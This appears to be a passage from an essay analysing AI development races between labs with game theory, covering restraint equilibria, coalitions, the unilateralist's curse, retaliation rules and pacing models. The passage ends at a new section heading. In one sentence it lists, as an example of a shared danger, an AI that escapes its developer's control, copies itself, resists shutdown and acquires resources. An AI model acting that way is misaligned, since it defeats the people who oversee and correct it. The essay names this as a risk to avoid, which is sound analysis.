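Raising the probability of disaster by only ten percentage points raises the tolerated rate from zero to two thirds. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than that, even among people who take it seriously. Two developers with the same interests could therefore disagree widely about how much doubt they can bear, and neither can be sure which estimate the other is using.

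The probabilities in the table are so high because they were calculated for a disaster only as bad as victory is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the tolerated failure rate is already 31 per cent when the chance of disaster is 11 per cent, and 70 per cent when the chance is 15 per cent.

The value a developer places on losing also affects how much doubt restraint can bear, though not whether joint restraint is an equilibrium. With a 52 per cent chance of disaster, and disaster back at −1, a developer that values a rival's friendly AI at 0.9 can tolerate a failure rate of 62.5 per cent. That rate falls to 25 per cent if the developer values the rival's AI at 0.5, and to 10 per cent if it values it at −0.5. So rivals who dislike each other may still have a safe equilibrium, but even slight doubt about each other's restraint is enough to make them leave it.

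All this assumes a single draw for disaster, however many developers race. If each racing developer adds its own draw with a 52 per cent chance of disaster, two racers both avoid disaster only 23 per cent of the time, and P falls to −0.60. S stays at −0.28, because a restrained developer with a racing rival faces only the rival's draw. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does. The same holds if the second racer adds less than a full draw, as long as it raises the overall chance of disaster from 52 to more than 59 per cent.

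When the danger is smaller, however, a second draw does not sustain restraint. If the danger is between about 14 and 50 per cent, a developer does best by racing against a restrained rival and holding back against a racer, so in equilibrium one races and the other holds back. The note's title refers to the difference between the two versions of the game. Developers who believe that the first friendly AI will immediately control the rest think they are in the version with one draw, where joint racing is always an equilibrium.

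The formula also works for payoffs in a race that people played for money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which the participant who got furthest won a prize of 100, and unsafe development was faster and paid more each round. Over the expected nine rounds, two participants who always choose safe development earn 59 each, including half the prize. A participant who is always safe earns 5.4 against a rival who is always unsafe. A participant who is always unsafe earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, but loses everything with a probability of up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

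At 10 per cent, T is far above R, so restraint is not an equilibrium. At 60 per cent, T is 48.6 and P is 27.2, and the tolerated failure rate is about 32 per cent. At 90 per cent, the tolerated failure rate rises to 97 per cent, because the winner of the race will probably lose everything and matching an unsafe rival gains only 1.4.

These figures don't apply directly to AI disasters, because in the experiment the risk fell only on the participant who took it. They also describe doubt only about a rival that always races. Fernández Domingos and Han show that a rival can instead choose unsafe development once and then copy its opponent. Against an opponent that always develops safely, this rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize at almost no risk. When they allow strategies like this, always choosing safe development is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Restraint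 that survives a lot of doubt about open racing may therefore still have no protection against a small breach.

### Doubts about the other side's doubts

If joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, the developers need some way of knowing which to expect. Van Damme's survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) describes this as a serious problem for the idea that rational players will reach an equilibrium, since a theory that allows two doesn't determine what each player should do. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed the problem by comparing how risky the equilibria are. In a game like the stag hunt, one equilibrium risk-dominates the other if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival equally likely to do either. Joint restraint is therefore risk-dominant when the tolerated failure rate is above 50 per cent.

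In the single-draw game, with disaster at −1 and a rival's win at 0.5, restraint becomes risk-dominant when the probability of disaster passes about 56 per cent. Between 50 and 56 per cent, both developers would be better off if both held back, and neither would gain by breaking restraint alone, but racing is the safer choice for a developer that doesn't know what the other will do. In the experimental game, restraint becomes risk-dominant when the maximum risk is about 66 per cent, just above the level in the middle version.

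Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, replaced the even odds with any probability p. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best reply whenever that player believes, with probability at least p, that the others will play theirs. The smaller the p, the more doubt about the others the equilibrium can survive. For joint restraint, the smallest p is 1 minus the tolerated failure rate, so at a 52 per cent chance of disaster each developer has to be at least 75 per cent sure that the other will show restraint. For joint racing, each has to be only 25 per cent sure that the other will race.

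They used this measure to study what happens when players are also unsure about each other's beliefs. The economist Ariel Rubinstein devised a well-known example in 1989, and a version of it fits AI developers. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the board of company A has secretly ordered it to race whatever happens. If there is no such order, A's computer automatically sends company B a message saying so. B's computer confirms the message, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost.

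If B hears nothing, either A has the order or A's message got lost. These are about equally likely, so B thinks there is just over a 50 per cent chance that A is racing. If B's tolerated failure rate is 25 per cent, it races. If A has no order and has sent its message but gets no confirmation, either the message got lost and B is racing, or the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived, so A races too. If B receives the message and confirms it but hears nothing more, it has the same doubt about whether A got the confirmation, so it also races.

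The same argument applies at each step of the chain, so both companies end up racing however many confirmations they have exchanged, even though both wanted to hold back in 99 per cent of cases. With a tolerated failure rate of 67 per cent, B would hold back even if it heard nothing, and the chain would never start.

Shin and colleagues proved the general result using the "belief potential" of a situation, which measures how strongly suspicion passes from one player's beliefs to the next. An equilibrium is the only one left if its p, how likely each player must think it is that the other will play it before doing the same, is below the belief potential. In the example the belief potential is just over one half, and racing needs a p of only 25 per cent. When developers tolerate less than a 50 per cent chance that a rival will race, even a tiny chance that one developer is committed to racing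 can undo restraint between two others who are not. Private reassurances do not solve the problem, but something that both developers see at the same moment, and see each other see, would stop the chain of suspicion, as a public inspection might.

### Six developers instead of two

Adding teams mostly raises the risk in the 2013 model, but adding developers also makes restraint harder for a simpler reason, which is that there are more of them to fail. If one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everybody, a developer has to consider the chance that at least one of its n − 1 rivals races. If each fails independently with probability q, this chance is

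1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1).

A developer in a group of six that tolerates a 25 per cent chance of restraint failing would hold back only if each of its five rivals had a failure rate of no more than about 5.6 per cent. If the others can absorb one racer without harm, so that only a second one spoils restraint, each rival can fail up to about 19 per cent of the time. The table gives the highest failure rate per rival for groups of different sizes.

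| Developers | 25% tolerance, one racer spoils restraint | 25% tolerance, one racer absorbed | 67% tolerance, one racer spoils restraint | 67% tolerance, one racer absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | any | 67% | any |
| 3 | 13% | 50% | 42% | 82% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 19% | 20% | 40% |
| 11 | 2.8% | 9.6% | 10% | 21% |

The same difference appears in the safety of the outcome. If each of six developers independently fails 5 per cent of the time, at least one fails in 26 per cent of cases, but two or more fail in only 3 per cent.

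Which columns apply depends on the kind of danger. For some dangers, one failure at any laboratory would be enough to threaten everyone. One example is an AI that escapes its developer's control and can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Others are a model that helps someone release a deadly pathogen and model weights that a developer publishes and cannot take back.

Many other harms fall mainly on the developer's own customers. If a laboratory releases an unreliable product, or one that gives bad medical advice, regulators can withdraw it while the rest of the industry carries on. Cyberattacks are an intermediate case, since careful developers may be able to strengthen defences faster than one careless developer's model can find weaknesses, but perhaps not if there are several such models. Job losses and the strain on institutions have no threshold. They grow with the speed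 of the whole industry, so even one developer racing among six adds to them.

Other laboratories and governments may be able to contain a rogue system today but not in two years, when such systems will be more capable. Restraint that can survive a 19 per cent failure rate for each rival now may then require a rate below 6 per cent, and the temptation to race will probably be greater too.

The figures in the table keep R − T the same even when the world can absorb one racer. But if the world can cope with one racer, a developer may decide to be that one, because it would get the advantage of speed without causing the disaster that was supposed to deter it. T would then rise above R, and restraint would stop being an equilibrium. The columns for one absorbed racer apply only if the racer itself still suffers, for instance because its own systems fail or because customers, courts or governments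 punish it.

The calculations also assume that developers fail independently. When one failure is enough to cause the danger, shared failures make restraint easier to sustain, because five rivals that always fail together are no worse than one. But when a single failure can be tolerated, shared failures remove much of the benefit of that tolerance. If six developers each fail 1 per cent of the time independently, two or more fail in about 0.15 per cent of cases. If they always fail together, this happens in 1 per cent of cases, about seven times as often.

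### Coalitions and rogue developers

Computer scientists have long had to design systems that work even when some machines are broken or hostile. In 2006 Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern applied this concern to game theory, where an ordinary equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by changing its strategy alone. They defined two stronger properties, which Halpern (2008) explains in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*.

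An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can gain by changing their strategies together, so no such group has an incentive to break the agreement. It is t-immune if the players who keep to it are no worse off whatever up to t others do.

In Halpern's example, n people are bargaining. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group gains by leaving, so the equilibrium in which everyone stays is k-resilient for every k. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single departure leaves everyone who stays with 0. This is a stag hunt with many players, and it becomes more fragile as the group grows. With two people, staying is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other leaves is no more than 50 per cent. With ten people, the limit is 7.4 per cent for each of the others, and with a hundred it is 0.7 per cent.

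In a stag hunt between two AI developers, joint restraint is resilient because neither gains by racing alone and the two do not gain if both race. But it is not immune, because a restrained developer's payoff falls from 3 to 0 if its rival races.

Even resilience is less certain with more developers. Suppose three developers face the single-draw game at a 52 per cent chance of disaster, and two of them consider racing together. The two would be equally likely to finish first, and each would get −0.16, so they have no reason to race. But if pooling their safety work cut the risk to 40 per cent, each would get 0.05, more than the 0 they get from restraint, while the third developer would get −0.10. An alliance of relatively careful developers can therefore break restraint that none of them would have broken alone.

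In the single-draw game, joint restraint cannot be both an equilibrium and immune. It is an equilibrium only if winning is not worth the risk of disaster. It is immune only if a rival's victory is worth that risk to the developer that loses, since otherwise the rival's racing leaves the loser worse off. These conditions conflict because a developer values a rival's victory less than its own. With the payoffs used here, an equilibrium requires a probability of disaster of at least 50 per cent, and immunity requires a probability of at most 33 per cent.

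*Does Nash Envy Immunity?* (Yu, 2018) proves that every finite two-player game has at least one equilibrium and at least one immune pair of strategies, but that in some games no equilibrium is immune. In the stag hunt, joint racing is both an equilibrium and immune, because a developer gets 1 when both race and 2 if its rival unexpectedly holds back, so the rival's change of mind cannot hurt it. Joint racing is not 2-resilient, though, because both developers would gain by stopping together. Fear of the other side's failures thus pushes developers towards the equilibrium they like less.

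A developer that would hold back whatever its rivals did can still be harmed if they race. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) compares immunity, which requires that faulty players not harm the others, with a weaker requirement that the economist Kfir Eliaz proposed in 2002. Eliaz required only that each player's strategy remain a best reply whatever a limited number of faulty players do. In the game with a separate draw for each racer, restraint at 52 per cent meets his requirement, but the restrained developer's payoff still falls from 0 to −0.28 if its rival races.

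How much a failure matters also depends on its form. Computer scientists distinguish machines that merely stop working from "Byzantine" ones, which may do anything (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021, *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults*). In a computer network, even a machine that stops can cause trouble, because the others are waiting for it. A developer that stops building AI does the others no harm, so this kind of failure doesn't threaten joint restraint, but a developer that carries on building does. Still, a developer that merely stops reporting what it is doing looks much like one with something to hide, and its rivals may race because of that suspicion.

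In some games, players can reach equilibria that are both resilient and immune with the help of a trusted mediator, who collects information from everyone and tells each player what to do. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern work out when players can achieve the same result just by talking among themselves. If up to k players might collude for gain and up to t might do anything, having more than 3k + 3t players is always enough. With one player of each kind, that means at least seven players. If the players accept a small chance of error, cryptography reduces the number to five, and an established system of digital signatures reduces it to three.

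A few developers could, in principle, coordinate by messaging one another, without a neutral go-between, even if one of them were malicious. But messages only help them settle on a plan and do not change S, the payoff of a developer that keeps to the plan while another ignores it and builds a dangerous AI.

### Failures with good intentions

Developers can also abandon restraint without slipping up or acting selfishly, because each must judge for itself whether racing would be good for the world. A company might conclude that it is the most careful developer and that everyone would be safer if it won the race. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects all the others, and assumes that every member cares only about the common good.

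The step has a true value V, which may be negative, but nobody knows it. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each agent has probability p of wrongly estimating a harmful step as good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for a single racer that spoils restraint. In the main example, V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so each agent goes wrong about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 65 per cent with six.

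Nobody in this model is biased, and the average opinion is likely to be right, but the most optimistic member decides for everyone. An error rate of 16 per cent is below the 25 per cent that restraint between two developers could survive in the example above. Among six developers, if one racer is enough to end restraint, it is almost three times the limit. Six well-meaning developers who know that each of them judges independently, with about this error rate, would therefore have reason to expect that one of the others will race, and so have reason to race themselves.

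The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having come to think that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom et al. do not claim that his decision was wrong, but it shows how a conscientious person can start a race because of a mistaken belief about a rival.

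Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. They can first share their evidence and reasoning, but they often still disagree afterwards, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step. They can also take into account that their own action matters only if everyone else has decided against it, which suggests that they are the ones who have misjudged. In the standard case, with V as likely to be positive as negative, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four agents, this stricter rule cuts the chance that somebody takes a step with a true value of −1 from about 50 to 9 per cent. They sometimes miss a good opportunity, but somebody still takes a step with a true value of +1 about 94 per cent of the time.

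This remedy suits developers who share a goal and differ only in judgement. A company with money or power at stake has another reason to trust an optimistic estimate, and nobody else can easily tell whether its optimism is sincere. Developers may also tend to make the same errors, since they read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. That would lower the chance that at least one of them goes wrong, but raise the chance that all of them do.

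The curse can also prevent a good agreement from starting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when an initiative needs everyone's participation and any one member can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Suppose an agreement to slow down has a true value of +1, and six developers judge it with the same errors as before. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is harmful, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one refuses to sign. A pact that takes effect once most of them have joined avoids this veto, but its members then face the danger from whoever stays out.

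## What the others do after a breach

In the games so far, each developer chooses once. Real developers choose again with every training run and can respond to what their rivals did last time. The prospect of that response can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1, and suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Both developers follow a rule that game theorists call "grim trigger": hold back until somebody races, then race forever. A developer that keeps to the rule gets 3 in every round. One that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good if

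3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least one half. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). So the threat of a renewed race can create a safe equilibrium where a single round has none, as long as the developers expect to go on competing for long enough and can see what each other did.

### Retaliation among developers that make mistakes

The rule works badly if developers sometimes race by accident. Suppose each of them does so in 1 per cent of the rounds in which it means to hold back. Two developers both avoid a mistake in about 98 per cent of rounds, so the first mistake comes after 50 rounds on average. With six developers, it comes after 17. From then on they all race, although none of them wanted to. Two developers that expect the game to last a hundred rounds get about 1.67 a round on average, instead of the 3 they would get without mistakes.

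A milder rule is tit for tat, under which a developer holds back in the first round and then copies whatever its rival did last. After one accidental breach, the two developers take turns racing. Each alternates between 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, which is much better than joint racing. But one of them is racing in every round, so the outcome is never safe again. If the developer due to hold back then races by mistake, both race permanently. If developers also sometimes held back by mistake, tit for tat would occasionally bring both back to restraint, but in the long run both would hold back in only a quarter of the rounds.

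Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies using tournaments between strategies, simulations in which successful strategies spread, and theoretical analysis. A generous version of tit for tat sometimes leaves a breach unpunished. A contrite version does not hit back when punished for its own mistake. The third strategy, Pavlov, changes its move whenever its last payoff was low, regardless of who was at fault.

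The table shows how two developers following the same rule would fare in the long run if each races by mistake 1 per cent of the time and never holds back by mistake.

| Rule | After one accidental breach | Rounds in which both hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both race forever | 0% |
| Tit for tat | They take turns racing | 0% |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one breach in three | The feud ends after about three rounds | 94% |
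| Contrite tit for tat | The other races once, then both hold back | 96% |
| Pavlov | Both race once, then both hold back | 96% |

If a developer forgives more than one breach in three, its rival can gain by breaching on purpose. A rival that races once and then returns to restraint gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next if the developer retaliates, so with that much forgiveness its expected loss is below 2. Pavlov is easier to exploit because it holds back every second round against a rival that always races. The rival then averages 3 a round, as much as it would get from joint restraint.

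Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to mistakes. Against players that have adapted, contrition works even better, because it restores cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. They concluded that Pavlov is not robust.

Contrition requires a developer to know that it has broken the agreement. A developer that broke it unknowingly would see the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliate in turn. Generosity works better for unknowing breaches, though it lets a secret cheat get away with some violations. Neither does much about a developer that changes its mind about the agreement or one that never stops breaking it.

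Even the best of these rules uses racing as the punishment. If six developers each answered a mistake with a single round of retaliation and then forgave it, about 11 per cent of rounds would still have an unsafe outcome, and the retaliation would account for half of those. Retaliation in a trade dispute only costs money, but if one round of racing can cause a disaster, the punishment is as dangerous as the breach.

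### Price wars on the railways

Cartels have long faced the problem of punishing a breach they cannot see. Their members agree to keep output low so that prices stay high, but each can gain by secretly selling more. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. An unexpectedly low price may mean that a member has cheated or that customers are buying less. If the price falls low enough, the members fight a price war of limited length and then go back to cooperating.

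Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war is a response to bad luck. The members must still fight these wars, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

The same logic applies to developers that see only signs of a breach, such as a rival's suspiciously strong new model. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that a breach produces such a sign half the time and that false alarms occur in 5 per cent of rounds without a breach. If the developers value later rounds as much as the present one, three rounds of joint racing after each sign are enough to deter cheating, and honest developers will spend about 13 per cent of their time racing because of false alarms. If false alarms occur in 20 per cent of rounds, the punishment has to last ten rounds and takes up two thirds of the time. At 25 per cent or more, no length of punishment deters a breach. Better evidence about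 what rivals are doing therefore reduces the danger even if every developer is honest.

The best-known evidence for this theory comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. The cartel, which was legal at the time, set official rates and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and cost alone explained the cartel's weekly prices, in favour of a model in which the railways switched between cooperation and competition.

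*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports Porter's estimate that the railways cooperated in 246 of 328 weeks. Contemporary press reports put the figure at only 203. On Porter's estimate, cooperation held throughout 1880 and 1883 and for half of 1881 and 1885, so it broke down repeatedly but also recovered.

Switching between cooperation and competition does not prove that the railways were following Green and Porter's rule. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), the economist Glenn Ellison notes that Porter's study does not show that price wars followed suspicious falls in demand. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994), Ellison had looked for what triggered the wars and found some support for the theory. Unexpected changes in demand seemed to start them, while four measures based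 on unusual market shares, which might have revealed cheating, explained little. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached the same conclusion with data on grain prices, finding that the railways started price wars after misjudging the New York grain market.

The railways' experience supports the idea that rivals can retaliate for a limited time and then cooperate again, at least when they are few and watch one another closely. But a price war cost the railways only money, and they could raise their rates again afterwards, whereas AI developers that end a race still have the models they built during it.

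### Retaliation that comes too late for the prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers copy one another's successful strategies instead of calculating the best one. Two developers compete for a prize B, which takes W rounds of safe work to reach, and they share a smaller income b in each round. Safe development costs c a round, while unsafe development costs nothing and is s times as fast. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe only some of the time faces a proportionally smaller risk.

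In a simulated population of 100 developers, some are always safe and some always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they begin safely and then play tit for tat. Developers tend to adopt the strategies of those that do better, and occasionally try a random one.

Suppose the prize is so near and so large that the income on the way hardly matters. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones also expect half, but they reach it s times as fast and may lose it. Joint safety is therefore better for both if p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent when unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. But safety spreads through the population only if it is risk-dominant, the better choice at even odds. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival, while an unsafe one gets the whole prize against a safe rival. The threshold is then

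p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers drift into a race that leaves them all worse off. In the upper part of this range, above 67 per cent, joint safety would be an equilibrium, but it tolerates too little doubt to win out.

Conditional safety doesn't lower the 78 per cent threshold. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round, then races at the same speed and never catches up. Its rival wins the whole prize, just as it would against a developer that never retaliated.

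Retaliation is more useful when the prize is distant and income from each round makes up most of the payoff. With an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no inspections, the formulas of Han and colleagues give a threshold of 64 per cent for the always safe strategy and 25 per cent for the conditionally safe one. That difference is somewhat misleading, because their formula applies the risk of losing everything to the always unsafe developer but not to the conditionally safe one, which also develops unsafely from the second round onwards. If the conditionally safe developer ran the same risk, its threshold would be 50 per cent, the same figure the paper's supplement gives for a disaster that hits both developers equally.

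Below 50 per cent, it is also more profitable for both developers to race than for both to develop safely, so the threat "if you race, so will we" deters neither. Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking in part of this range, but their measure of welfare counts only the developers' earnings and leaves out harm to everyone else.

More developers make matters worse. In a race among N developers for a near prize, a conditionally safe developer holds back only if every other developer did so in the round before. Safety spreads if p is above

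1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. For five developers the threshold is 94 per cent and for six it is 95 per cent, while joint safety is still better for all of them from 33 per cent. One unsafe developer in the group is enough to take the prize.

In these simulations, developers occasionally choose a strategy at random but never make mistakes in carrying out a strategy. If they did, two conditionally safe developers would be as vulnerable to an accidental breach as any pair playing tit for tat. Real people may react less mechanically, and Fernández Domingos and Han found in their experiment that falling behind drives people towards unsafe development.

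In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled races in which each developer competes with only some of the others, instead of all of them. The results hardly changed when each developer had four rivals on a grid, but unsafe development became much rarer when a few developers had many rivals and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. However, their populations had between 100 and 1,024 developers, so the result may apply more to the many companies that build AI products than to the few that compete at the frontier.

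### Waiting for the rival to catch up

Developers can retaliate without all racing together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an equilibrium in which a developer that has fallen behind catches up while the leader waits. Firms in this model can pause and resume whenever they like, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model a firm that stopped could not start again.

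Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits arrives at a rate that may rise with the firm's distance from the threshold. The hazard comes from models that already exist, so pausing removes it only once the threshold has caught up.

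At each moment before a disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability A′ earns

exp(αA − βA′),

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but both earn more if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance at the same speed as the threshold. If they are level but somewhat above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level, and the leader chooses its best response to that racing. When the leader is only slightly ahead of the follower and slightly above the threshold, its best response is to wait.

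The effective hazard determines which strategy is an equilibrium. It is the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Not sustainable |
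| 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff depends on what a firm can guarantee itself by racing. If it races from a tie, its rival can at best keep up, so it earns at least what joint racing would bring. In the example, for every unit of current profit, joint racing is worth 1/(2 + h), where h is the effective hazard, and joint pacing is worth 0.4. If h is below 0.5, joint racing is worth more, so no promise by the rival can keep a firm from racing. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

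Between the cutoffs, the game is a stag hunt that the firms play continuously. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, so joint racing is worth 0.3448. One firm is exactly at the safety threshold, the other is 0.1 behind, and a racing firm gains 1 per unit of time. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the follower draws level after 0.2 units. If the follower then slows down too, the slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, the slowdown is worth 0.3396. In that case, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and would have done better to race from the start.

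The loss from a failed slowdown is about 1.5 per cent, much less than the gain from a successful one. By these figures, the leader should slow down even if it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the follower will keep racing, as long as it can see what the follower does after catching up and respond at once. With a lead of 0.2, it should slow down only if it thinks that chance is no more than about 52 per cent, and with a lead of 0.3 it should not slow down.

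### Which breaches the developers repair

Fudenberg and Koh draw the game as a diagram, with the leader's distance above the safety threshold on the horizontal axis and the gap between the firms on the vertical axis. When both firms race above the threshold, their position moves right and the gap stays the same. When the leader pauses and the follower races, their position moves left and down, towards safety and a tie. The leader pauses in one region of the diagram and keeps racing beyond it.

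Their formulas give the edge of the pausing region for the example with a hazard of 0.9.

| Leader's distance above safety | Largest gap at which it waits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 0 |

Suppose both firms are pacing on the threshold and one starts to race by mistake while the other keeps pacing. The racing firm's lead and its distance above safety each grow by 0.5 per unit of time. If it notices the mistake when both numbers are 0.2, its best choice is to pause. The other firm catches up in 0.2 units of time, both firms wait another 0.2 units for safety to reach them, and then both pace again. If the racing firm notices only after both numbers have passed about 0.22, it does better to keep its lead and race forever. The other firm cannot then restore restraint, however willing it is to forgive.

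This repair works much like contrite tit for tat, since the firm that broke the agreement gives up its lead and does not object when the other races. It improves on retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because it takes away the gains of the breach without adding risk. A firm racing to catch up is still below the frontier. The follower should race as fast as it can, because the longer it takes, the less reason the leader has to wait. A rule that slowed every developer equally would prevent the follower from catching up this way.

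But even a repaired breach carries a risk of disaster. With the hazard in this example, a breach that reaches 0.2 above safety has about a 40 per cent chance of causing disaster, counting both the race and the wait. For a breach half as large, the chance is about 12 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers to illustrate the theorem, not to describe real AI, so the absolute figures mean little. The comparison is more informative, since doubling the size of a breach roughly quadruples the chance of disaster while that chance is small.

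In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately, so if one starts racing from a tie, the other does too before the first has built a lead. Large gaps arise only if the firms start out unequal or one of them responds late. A delay before rivals can see a new AI model makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Harsher threats and other kinds of cooperation

Fudenberg and Koh show that in this model, a threat to race forever after any departure (grim trigger) deters no more breaches than an offer to catch up and forgive. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat is credible, and grim trigger sustains pacing on exactly the same condition as the forgiving strategy, which is that pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Forgiveness is the better policy because a single mistake would end restraint under grim trigger. Above the upper cutoff, racing forever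 would hurt the firm making the threat too much for its rival to believe it, but pacing no longer needs the threat.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, doubling it has the same effect as halving both cutoffs. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, the equilibrium in which both firms race can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

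The firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms are patient enough, there can be an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development, each tolerating the other's turn in return for its own, and both earn more than they would by pacing. An industry that keeps its agreements may therefore still run a risk that outsiders would not accept, particularly as the model includes only the firms' lost profits and not the damage to the public.

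At the other extreme, if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms care little enough about the distant future, firms tied on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster, which holds in every equilibrium if safety moves at more than half the speed of racing and firms are impatient enough. A firm can always pause and rely on its rival's wish to survive, so it is sure to earn a certain minimum, and very dangerous paths would leave the firms with less.

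### When a lead may be decisive

All these responses come after the breach, so they deter it only if the breacher still has something to lose by then. Return to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 90 per cent chance of another round. Suppose a breach has some probability w of putting the developer permanently ahead, so that it gets 5 in every later round instead of 1. Grim trigger then deters a breach only if

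3 ≥ 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (1 + 4w),

that is, if w is no more than about 44 per cent. If permanent dominance is worth 20 a round instead of 5, the limit drops to about 9 per cent. No longer or harsher retaliation would help, since the rule already threatens a race that never ends.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such prize. Profits rise smoothly with a firm's lead, and a rival that can respond at once prevents a lead from opening up. With a constant hazard, a larger β, which means that each firm's progress hurts the other more, therefore makes pacing easier to sustain. A firm that races causes its rival to race too, so it gains only from their joint progress, which is worth less when β is large. If a firm could open a lead before its rival responded, a larger β would instead make the lead more valuable.

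The exact form of retaliation therefore matters less than whether AI competition is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model or to the race for a near prize that Han and colleagues describe. Today's developers earn money from each AI system and regularly overtake one another, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better. Aschenbrenner's prediction that a lead of months could become permanent describes a near prize. Both could be right about different periods, in which case the threat of a renewed race would deter breaches for years and then lose its force as the decisive stage approached, when a breach would also be most dangerous.

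A developer that expects a breach to be decisive also has less reason to forgive. A railway loses little by letting one breach in three pass, because the worst result is a bad quarter, but a developer that waits to learn whether its rival made a mistake may not get another chance to respond. It may therefore race at the first suspicious sign, and its rival, knowing this, has reason to do the same.

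Fear of disaster does not depend on a rival's response in this way, because a developer faces the danger as soon as it crosses the safety threshold, before any rival can react. A near prize weakens this motive too, since a bigger prize justifies a bigger risk.

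## Breaches that are discovered late

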